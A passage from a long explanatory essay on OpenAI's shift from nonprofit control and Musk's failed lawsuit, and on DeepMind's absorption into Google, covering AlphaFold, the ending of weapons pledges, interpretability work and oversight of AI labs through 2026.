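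In exchange, the nonprofit got its 26 percent, compared with a reported stake of about 2 percent in 2023. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, argued that this was better for the public and described the Foundation as one of the best-resourced philanthropic organizations ever, with money to spend before AGI arrives. The Foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting society against AI's risks, but gave no timetable.

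Whether the exchange was fair depends on how much OpenAI eventually produces for its owners. Suppose the caps had limited investors and employees to a total of $1 trillion, leaving aside the nonprofit's earlier 2 percent. The nonprofit would then receive the same amount under either arrangement if OpenAI produced about $1.35 trillion. If OpenAI produced $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would receive $312 billion with its shares, compared with $200 billion under the caps. If OpenAI produced $5 trillion, the nonprofit would receive $1.3 trillion with its shares, compared with $4 trillion under the caps. OpenAI has never published the real caps, so outsiders cannot calculate the real break-even point.

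The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many. The warrant may return part of what the nonprofit lost, but Not For Private Gain raises the concern that it also rewards the Foundation for speed, when its safety committee is supposed to be willing to slow the company down.

OpenAI designed the cap for the case in which AGI makes one company extremely rich, the outcome that had worried the founders in 2015. The new arrangement is probably better for the nonprofit if OpenAI becomes only a very successful company, and worse if AGI makes it as rich as the founders feared.

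### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in 2024, and the trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. His main claim was that they had broken a charitable trust. Such a trust can arise when someone gives money for a specific charitable purpose and the recipient accepts it on those terms. Musk said he had given $38 million for a nonprofit that would develop AI openly and for everyone. He also accused Altman and Brockman of unjustly enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

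Musk wanted Altman removed from the board, the for-profit structure ended and up to $150 billion paid to OpenAI's charitable arm. His lawyers relied partly on messages from 2015, in which Musk said governance was critical and Altman replied with a plan for a "pure play" nonprofit.

OpenAI answered that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk had sued because he had failed to get control of the company. Its lawyers also argued that his donations were too general to create a trust, and that OpenAI had spent them years earlier. They pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was now worth roughly $200 billion.

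The founding documents support OpenAI's literal claim that it made no permanent promise. None of them ruled out a profit-making subsidiary, and the nonprofit still exists. But a donor who read OpenAI's tax application in 2016 would hardly have expected investors to own most of the business, so OpenAI may still have disappointed an expectation that it encouraged.

#### Why the verdict does not settle the matter

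On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors unanimously found, after less than two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She adopted the finding and dismissed his claims the same day, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it.

Musk had three years to sue. He went to court in 2024, so his claims were too late if he knew, or should have known, about the alleged wrong before 2021. He had received draft terms for OpenAI's capped-profit company in 2018. OpenAI announced the company and Microsoft's first $1 billion investment in 2019, and GPT-3 was already a paid product in 2020. Musk said he did not recognise a breach until he learned of Microsoft's $10 billion deal in late 2022, but the jurors did not accept this.

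The jurors found that Musk had waited too long to sue, a verdict they could have reached whatever they thought of Altman. They therefore never had to decide whether Musk's donations created a trust or whether anyone broke it. They also did not decide the claim against Microsoft, or whether Musk's attempts to hire away OpenAI's staff should count against him, as OpenAI argued.

Even a full verdict would not have addressed much of what people mean when they say that OpenAI betrayed its ideals. The judge repeatedly stopped both sides from presenting evidence about AI safety, because the case was about a trust, not the dangers of the technology. She also remarked, without the jury present, on the irony that Musk was building his own for-profit AI company.

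Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The dismissal still stood in December 2026. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the appeal may be difficult because the deadline depended on a question of fact. Murray and Andhov expect the appeals court to consider only a narrow point, such as when a reasonable person would have noticed that OpenAI had changed.

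They also argue that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties. Musk had great wealth, a personal grievance and thousands of pages of evidence, and he still did not get an answer. That leaves enforcement to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who chose in 2025 to negotiate conditions rather than sue.

### The argument from the cost of computing

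OpenAI's best defense is that it could not have done the work on donations. In October 2019 Altman predicted that it would "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised". Vanian noted that United Way, which calls itself the largest privately funded nonprofit in the world, raises $4.6 billion a year. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round, as much as United Way collects in 26 years. Deutscher cites a July report by The Information that OpenAI has committed to more than $665 billion of chips and data centers.

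Altman was right about the cost. OpenAI's revenue as a nonprofit was about $129 million in its first four years, and nothing suggests that donors would have given a thousand times as much. If OpenAI had stayed as it was in 2018, it would almost certainly have dropped out of the race to build the most capable systems. Its leaders believed they could influence how AGI turned out only if they stayed at the front of that race.

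Critics can most reasonably object to that belief. The cost of computing shows that a leading laboratory needs investors, but not that OpenAI had to be one. It could have concentrated on safety research or advised governments with far less money. It is hard to know whether this would have done more good. A smaller OpenAI would have had less influence over the industry, but would also have put less pressure on Google and others to hurry.

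Critics who accept that OpenAI needed investors can still ask why it had to remove the cap. Microsoft invested $13 billion while returns were still capped, so investors were willing to accept some limit. OpenAI's answer, in effect, is that this was not enough money. Fortune (2025) described the restructuring as lifting long-standing restrictions on raising capital, and the $122 billion arrived five months later. The timing fits that explanation, but OpenAI was also selling far more by then and would have attracted more money under any structure.

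Not For Private Gain objects to a change in OpenAI's purpose. OpenAI set up its company in 2019 to pay for AGI that the nonprofit would govern, but in 2025 it gave up the nonprofit's general right to govern AGI and kept the company. The cost of computing can explain why OpenAI needed a business, but it does much less to explain why the business ended up with rights that OpenAI had reserved for the public.

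### The founding promises in December 2026

OpenAI now plans to sell shares to the public. *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) reported Brockman's remark that most of OpenAI's revenue comes from business customers. Investors valued the company at $852 billion in the spring. In September it hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but interest fell short, and it lowered its target to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Sources told Bloomberg that $11 billion had arrived by 6 November. As of 1 December the round was still open and OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026).

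A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because only the Foundation can decide to give up its Class N shares. It must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to any change that would remove its sole right to appoint directors. The agreement gives the attorney general no veto, but the notice would leave time to go to court. However, new shareholders would have paid for a share of future profits, and OpenAI has already committed to buy computing worth about 13 years of its current revenue. A safety committee that stopped an important product would therefore risk much more money than the board did in 2023.

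| What OpenAI promised or hoped for | What had happened by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| To work without needing a financial return | Investors hold ordinary shares with no limit on profits, and OpenAI plans a listing | Abandoned |
| To encourage researchers to publish | OpenAI published GPT-2 in full but has kept back key details of its leading models since 2023 | Kept at first, then largely abandoned |
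| To share any patents with the world | The Charter left this out in 2018, and Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property until April 2026 | Abandoned |
| To use its property only for charitable purposes | The nonprofit survives and owns shares worth about $200 billion by the spring, but gave up its claim to profits above the cap | Kept in form, disputed in substance |
| To distribute AI as broadly as is safely possible | A great many people can use the models, but OpenAI and its partners run them | Partly kept |
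| To stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI | The company must publish the Charter, but its certificate does not contain this commitment | Untested |
| To put a good outcome for all above its own interest | The Foundation can halt a release, but most of its directors also direct the company | Undecided |

The promises OpenAI abandoned were mostly specific ones that would have cost it money every year. Those that remain are either vague or apply to a situation that has not arisen, so OpenAI's record so far gives little evidence of whether it would keep them if they became expensive too. The abandoned promises do not prove that the founders were insincere, since a company under financial pressure will naturally give up its most expensive commitments first.

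In mid-November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its safety work from inside the company. This gives outsiders a better way to check that work. Unlike DeepMind's ethics board, the four groups are publicly known and publish their own findings. OpenAI can still set what each group examines, remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication. The assessors can warn the public about a model, but only OpenAI's management and the two boards can stop its release.

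## DeepMind becomes the centre of Google's AI business, 2019 to 2026

DeepMind's founders never got a board like OpenAI's in 2023, which had the legal power to overrule the people running the business. They had asked Alphabet for something close to it for years, but in late April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that the talks were over. According to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report by Parmy Olson, the founders had suggested giving DeepMind a nonprofit legal structure. They argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google replied that this made no sense given how much it had invested.

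That was a natural answer for an owner to give, and OpenAI had already found out how little donors would pay instead.

Olson also reported that the Advanced Technology Review Council, made up mostly of senior Google executives, would oversee DeepMind's future work. The founders had once proposed a nine-member board on which Alphabet would have had three seats. Neither company explained what had happened to the ethics board. Ford's readers in 2018 could have expected a working board to review DeepMind's most advanced technology, and by 2021 there was one, but Google's managers ran it.

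### Who paid, and what the accounts show

DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019. The next year it made its first profit, £43.8 million, because its turnover more than tripled from £265.5 million to £826.2 million, as ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* reported. Nearly all of its sales were to other Alphabet companies.

DeepMind's turnover rose by £561 million but its bottom line improved by only £521 million, so its costs must have risen, and the whole improvement came from Alphabet paying more. DeepMind gave no specific reason for this, and ITPro mentions a suspicion of creative accounting. Google may also have been using much more of DeepMind's work. Outsiders can't tell, because no market sets the price of that work. If Google pays DeepMind an extra £100 million for the same research, DeepMind's profit rises by £100 million, Google's falls by the same amount,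 and Alphabet's total profit doesn't change.

DeepMind's financial accounts are better evidence of Google's patience. DeepMind spent £473 million on staff in 2019, up from £398 million the year before, and Alphabet wrote off about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. Ford's readers had reason to expect Google to fund long-term research without demanding quick profits, and it did so for at least six years.

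### AlphaFold

The spending behind those losses helped to fund AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its chain of amino acids. In 2020 DeepMind entered the second version in CASP, a contest that biologists hold every two years. The organisers give teams the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and roughly reflects the share of the protein that a team has placed correctly. AlphaFold's median score was 92.4, and the organisers regard about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

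This breakthrough came two years after Hassabis told Ford that AI was "on the cusp" of helping with basic science and that he hoped for breakthroughs within ten years.

In July 2021 DeepMind published the method and the code, and opened a free database with the European Bioinformatics Institute. The database began with about 350,000 predicted structures, including those of nearly every human protein, and a year later held more than 200 million. Scientists anywhere could look up a predicted structure in seconds, when measuring it might have taken a doctoral student years. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures. The other half went to David Baker, who designs new proteins.

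In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Manyika and Hassabis, 2026), Hassabis argues that the approach worked because most things in nature have a stable structure that has survived over time, which suggests there is a pattern for a neural network to learn. DeepMind has kept looking for such patterns, and a headline on NewsNow's *DeepMind news* describes its AlphaGenome Atlas as a map of all 9 billion possible human DNA changes. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, and each could change into any of three others.

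DeepMind was less open with the next version, AlphaFold 3, which it released in May 2024 without the code. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including possible drugs. Many scientists protested, and DeepMind released the code six months later for academic use only. By then the program had commercial value for Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that Alphabet had created in 2021 with Hassabis in charge.

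Medicine has moved more slowly than science, as Koller and Russell had warned Ford. Isomorphic was seeking a valuation of up to $50 billion in October 2026 (Koopman, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s London AI drug spinout eyes $50bn valuation*), but had no medicine on the market. In August 2026, Hassabis wrote that it was "time for AI to prove its unequivocal value to the world" by helping to cure diseases such as cancer. A reader in 2018 who expected patients to benefit widely by 2023 was too hopeful. The expectation about protein structures came true faster and more completely than anything else Hassabis discussed with Ford.

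### ChatGPT and the race

In November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Hassabis told TIME that he would "advocate *not* moving fast and breaking things". He compared some people in the field to experimentalists who don't realise that they are holding dangerous material. Sebastian Mallaby proposed writing a book about him in the week that ChatGPT went viral. Hassabis told him that "this is war" and that "they've parked the tanks in my front yard", according to TBPN Digest (2026).

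The second remark is hard to reconcile with what Ford's readers would have expected, that laboratories would feel little pressure to cut corners, although someone can deplore a race and still be determined to win it. In 2018 Hassabis denied only that AI was a race between countries, and he later gave up that position too. In February 2025 he and James Manyika, by then a senior Google executive, signed a statement that referred to "a global competition taking place for AI leadership".

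DeepMind stopped being a separate laboratory in April 2023, when Google responded to ChatGPT by merging it with Google Brain, the research group that Jeff Dean had built inside Google. Pichai and Hassabis wrote in their announcement, *Google DeepMind*, that the new unit of the same name would develop more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". The merger also ended the overlap that Dean had described to Ford, in which Google paid for two large groups with similar goals.

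Hassabis gained a good deal from the merger. As head of DeepMind, he had chosen its research problems but had little say over Google's products. As chief executive of the combined unit, he ran the development of Gemini, the family of models on which Google was staking its future. DeepMind's staff had less to gain, because Google's commercial needs had made catching up with OpenAI the most important problem on their research roadmap.

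Google moved more of the business into the unit over the next two years. In April 2024 Pichai reorganised model research and responsible-AI work to improve "velocity and execution across the company", according to his memo in *Building for our AI future*. The team behind the Gemini app joined that October. Google had reason to want researchers and product staff closer together. Earlier in 2024 the app had produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis, and employees said its bad answers had slipped through testing because of a rush to ship. The pictures came from an older model, separate from Gemini, that Google had attached to the app to release the feature faster.

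By August 2026 the Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026), Hassabis told his staff that they had become "the AI engine room of Google" as he gave up the daily running of DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had joined DeepMind in its early days, would lead it and report to Pichai. He had already reported directly to Pichai for more than a year as Google's chief AI architect (Reuters, *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development*, 2025).

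Kavukcuoglu did not get the title of chief executive. In *Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers said the laboratory was losing some of its independence without its own chief executive. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". They also saw power moving from London to Google's headquarters in California, where Kavukcuoglu works. A Google spokesperson denied this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy over its research.

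The engineers spoke anonymously during a bad summer. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates. The engineers blamed its weakness at writing code, so the delays aren't evidence that Google put safety first. Jumper had left for Anthropic in June, the same week that Gemini's co-leader Noam Shazeer left for OpenAI. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks "because it is a race". Still, the direction the engineers described agrees with the public record since 2021. Google has since released Gemini 4, which is among the strongest public models.

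Hassabis told Ford that Google had agreed to let DeepMind run its own research and culture. DeepMind broadly had that autonomy until 2023. AlphaFold is good evidence of this, since Google had no obvious product that needed protein structures. After 2023 the promise made less sense, because DeepMind had become Google's main AI effort.

### Fewer papers

In 2018 Hassabis supported his answer about the race by saying that DeepMind published its papers openly. In April 2025 the Financial Times, which had interviewed current and former researchers, reported that DeepMind had tightened its rules. Papers on generative AI that it considered strategic now had to wait six months, and researchers had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. Those interviewed also said DeepMind was reluctant to release work that might help competitors or make Gemini look worse than rival models.

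A six-month delay gives DeepMind time to put an idea into a product before anyone can copy it, and other scientists still get the result eventually. This is a fairly mild restriction, milder than OpenAI's practice of withholding the main details of its models altogether. Holding back unfavorable comparisons is more troubling, because the public could learn about a product's faults from those papers, which contain no secret for a rival to exploit. But the evidence for this practice comes from anonymous sources, as did the complaints about layers of approval that Hodson reported in 2019.

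DeepMind still publishes a lot, and it gives away smaller models called Gemma, which people had downloaded more than 900 million times by August 2026. Its openness now depends on how much the work is worth to Google. A biologist studying malaria can use AlphaFold's database for free, but a researcher will learn little from DeepMind's papers about how Google trained its best version of Gemini. The practice Hassabis described to Ford did not last for the work that matters most to Google's business, though he never promised that it would.

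### The end of the weapons pledge

Google made two promises about military work. The first was the private condition of the 2014 sale, which covered only DeepMind's technology. The second was public. In June 2018, after employees had protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, Google listed weapons among the things it would not use AI to build. It did not give up all military work. The Next Web traces what followed:

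| Date | What Google did |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Pledged not to pursue AI for weapons or surveillance |
| December 2022 | Won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract |
| February 2025 | Removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles |
| December 2025 | Supplied Gemini for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot service |
| March 2026 | Gave Gemini agents to the Pentagon's workforce of 3 million, on unclassified systems |
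| April 2026 | Extended this to classified networks |

The private condition ended without any announcement. By April 2025 Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the American and Israeli militaries. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, asked Hassabis whether he had compromised for the chance to build AGI. "No, I don't think so," Hassabis answered. He said the world had become much more dangerous and nobody could take it for granted that democratic values would win. He added that anyone could now download models nearly as good as the best, so armies would have the technology whatever Google did. He said DeepMind would make a special effort in areas such as cyber defense and biosecurity, where he thought it had a moral duty to help.

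The argument about downloadable models is somewhat persuasive for routine office work. It is weaker for the Pentagon, which was paying for Google's own models and presumably thought them worth the money. Hassabis also told Perrigo that "nothing's changed about our principles", because Google had always weighed benefits against harms. But only Google can apply that balancing test, and it had just deleted a rule that outsiders could check.

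Google retained little control under its classified deal of April 2026, which lets the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". According to International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, the contract bars autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but also says Google cannot veto the government's lawful operational decisions. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) adds that Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI kept full discretion over its own. Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

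None of this proves that DeepMind's work has gone into a weapon that attacks without human judgment, the use Hassabis opposed in 2018. But Google would probably be among the last to know of such a weapon, since the military runs the models on secret networks. Google repeated after the deal that AI should not carry out such attacks without "appropriate human oversight", in the words of Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, but Bostrom's 19-year-old with the red button might well meet that standard.

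Google did pull out of one project, a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review in February 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reported the withdrawal, citing Bloomberg. Google's internal reviewers can apparently stop a project, but nobody outside Google knows what test they used or why the classified deal passed it two months later.

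By then, Anthropic had refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling it a supply-chain risk and ordering the military to stop using its products. Google's leaders could fairly say they faced a harder choice than in 2018.

The staff had also lost much of their influence. In 2018 the protests over Maven persuaded Google not to renew the contract. Fortune (2026) contrasts this with April 2026, when Google went ahead with the classified deal although close to 600 employees had signed a letter against it. Turner resigned in June. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the research engineer Sofia Liguori left in October because of the military contracts, not speculative fears about an AI apocalypse.

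### Black boxes, eight years on

Hassabis told Ford that most AI systems would stop being black boxes within a decade. Two years of that decade remain, and he now sounds less confident. In 2025 he told Perrigo that keeping control of AI systems, interpreting what they do and giving them limits they cannot remove was "an extremely difficult challenge". He thought the size of the risk was unknown, since very clever people disagreed about it.

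DeepMind did build the tools he had described, and in 2024 its researchers released a large set of them to help others examine Gemma. The tools are meant to separate a network's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which a person might recognise, such as a mention of a particular city. In March 2025 the team reported that these features were worse than a much simpler method at detecting whether a user had harmful intentions. The team decided to give this line of work a lower priority.

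That was only one technique, and reporting failures honestly helps a young science advance. But AI systems have changed faster than the tools for explaining them. In November 2026 Kavukcuoglu described how AI models were helping Google build better AI, according to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026). Engineers who cannot fully explain one model will find it even harder to explain a successor that the model helped design.

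### Trust and a seat at the table

After the ethics board and the talks with Alphabet failed, Hassabis changed his mind about how to keep AI safe. He came to think that safety depends on trust and on taking part when the people in charge make decisions, and that governance structures matter much less.

His experience gives him some reason to think so. The ethics board was required by contract but met only once. OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to remove their chief executive in November 2023, but they had to reinstate him within five days. Hassabis gained influence by staying at Google. If DeepMind had left with $5 billion, he would have had no say over how Google tested Gemini or when the company released it.

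But outsiders cannot check what a person with a seat at the table does there. Hassabis was still DeepMind's chief executive when Google signed the classified deal. Either he supported it and did not use his position to preserve the condition he had demanded in 2014, or he opposed it and lacked the power to prevent it. His answers to Perrigo make the first more likely, but the public would have seen the same result either way.

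A written rule can fail too, and Google abandoned its public pledge on weapons as well as the private condition of 2014. But the public pledge had a visible end. Employees compared the old text with the new one in February 2025, and organisers of DeepMind's union trace their campaign to that month. Nobody can give a date for the end of the private condition. Critics also had a written commitment to cite when Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, several weeks before publishing a safety report on it. TIME reported that 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the commitment, which it had signed at a summit in Seoul the year before. Google said it was honouring its commitments.

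Trust also depends on particular people, who can leave. Larry Page, whose sympathy DeepMind's founders had relied on, stepped back from running Google. Suleyman left for Google in 2019 and later joined Microsoft. Turner spent months arguing inside Google against military work and tried to enlist Dean, then Google's chief scientist, as an ally. Turner resigned, and Dean left two months later.

Dean's next step is a small piece of evidence against Hassabis's view. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Dean co-founded a public benefit corporation and told the New York Times that working outside a public company would leave room for decisions not purely in the company's financial interest. After 27 years at Google, with as good a seat at the table as any scientist there, he evidently thought a company's legal form made some difference.

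Hassabis's own move in August 2026 tests his theory more directly. He still works closely with Pichai on what his note calls "strategic and global AGI matters", and he advises Kavukcuoglu, but an adviser doesn't decide when to release a model. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) called the change the biggest upheaval among AI executives since Altman's brief dismissal. Hassabis presented it as his own choice, made so that he could concentrate on the arrival of AGI, and that may be true. Some of his staff wondered whether he would eventually leave. If he did, no public rule would require Google to replace him with someone who shared his concerns.

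### Who oversees DeepMind in late 2026

Most of the checks on a DeepMind model before its release are internal to Google. In 2025 DeepMind described two internal councils, one for responsibility and safety and another, led by Legg, for AGI. Google has also published a safety framework that lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a serious cyberattack, and sets out how it will respond when a model comes close to having one. Outsiders can compare the framework with Google's published reports on its models, but they can't attend the councils, and Google can change the framework whenever it likes.

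Above the councils, Kavukcuoglu answers to Pichai, who answers to Alphabet's board. Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin hold a little over half of the shareholder votes, so together they can replace the board. Brin has come out of retirement to work on Gemini, and one engineer told Nolan that Brin was far more visible around the team than Hassabis.

The British company that Google bought still exists and files a *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* every year. Anyone can look up DeepMind's turnover and staff costs in these reports, but they contain less information about its power to refuse an instruction.

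The only serious attempt to add an outside check in 2026 came from DeepMind's staff. Employees in London began a union campaign in May, and Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily. On 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that settles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) relays a WIRED report in which a union official said management had treated the talks as box-ticking and DeepMind said it had acted in good faith.

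The organisers want the right to refuse work on ethical grounds, above all on technology that lets armies automate killing. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, expected about 1,200 people to get a vote soon. Winning it would not by itself secure that right, because when the committee orders a British employer to recognise a union, the employer normally has to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays. Google could therefore refuse to discuss weapons.
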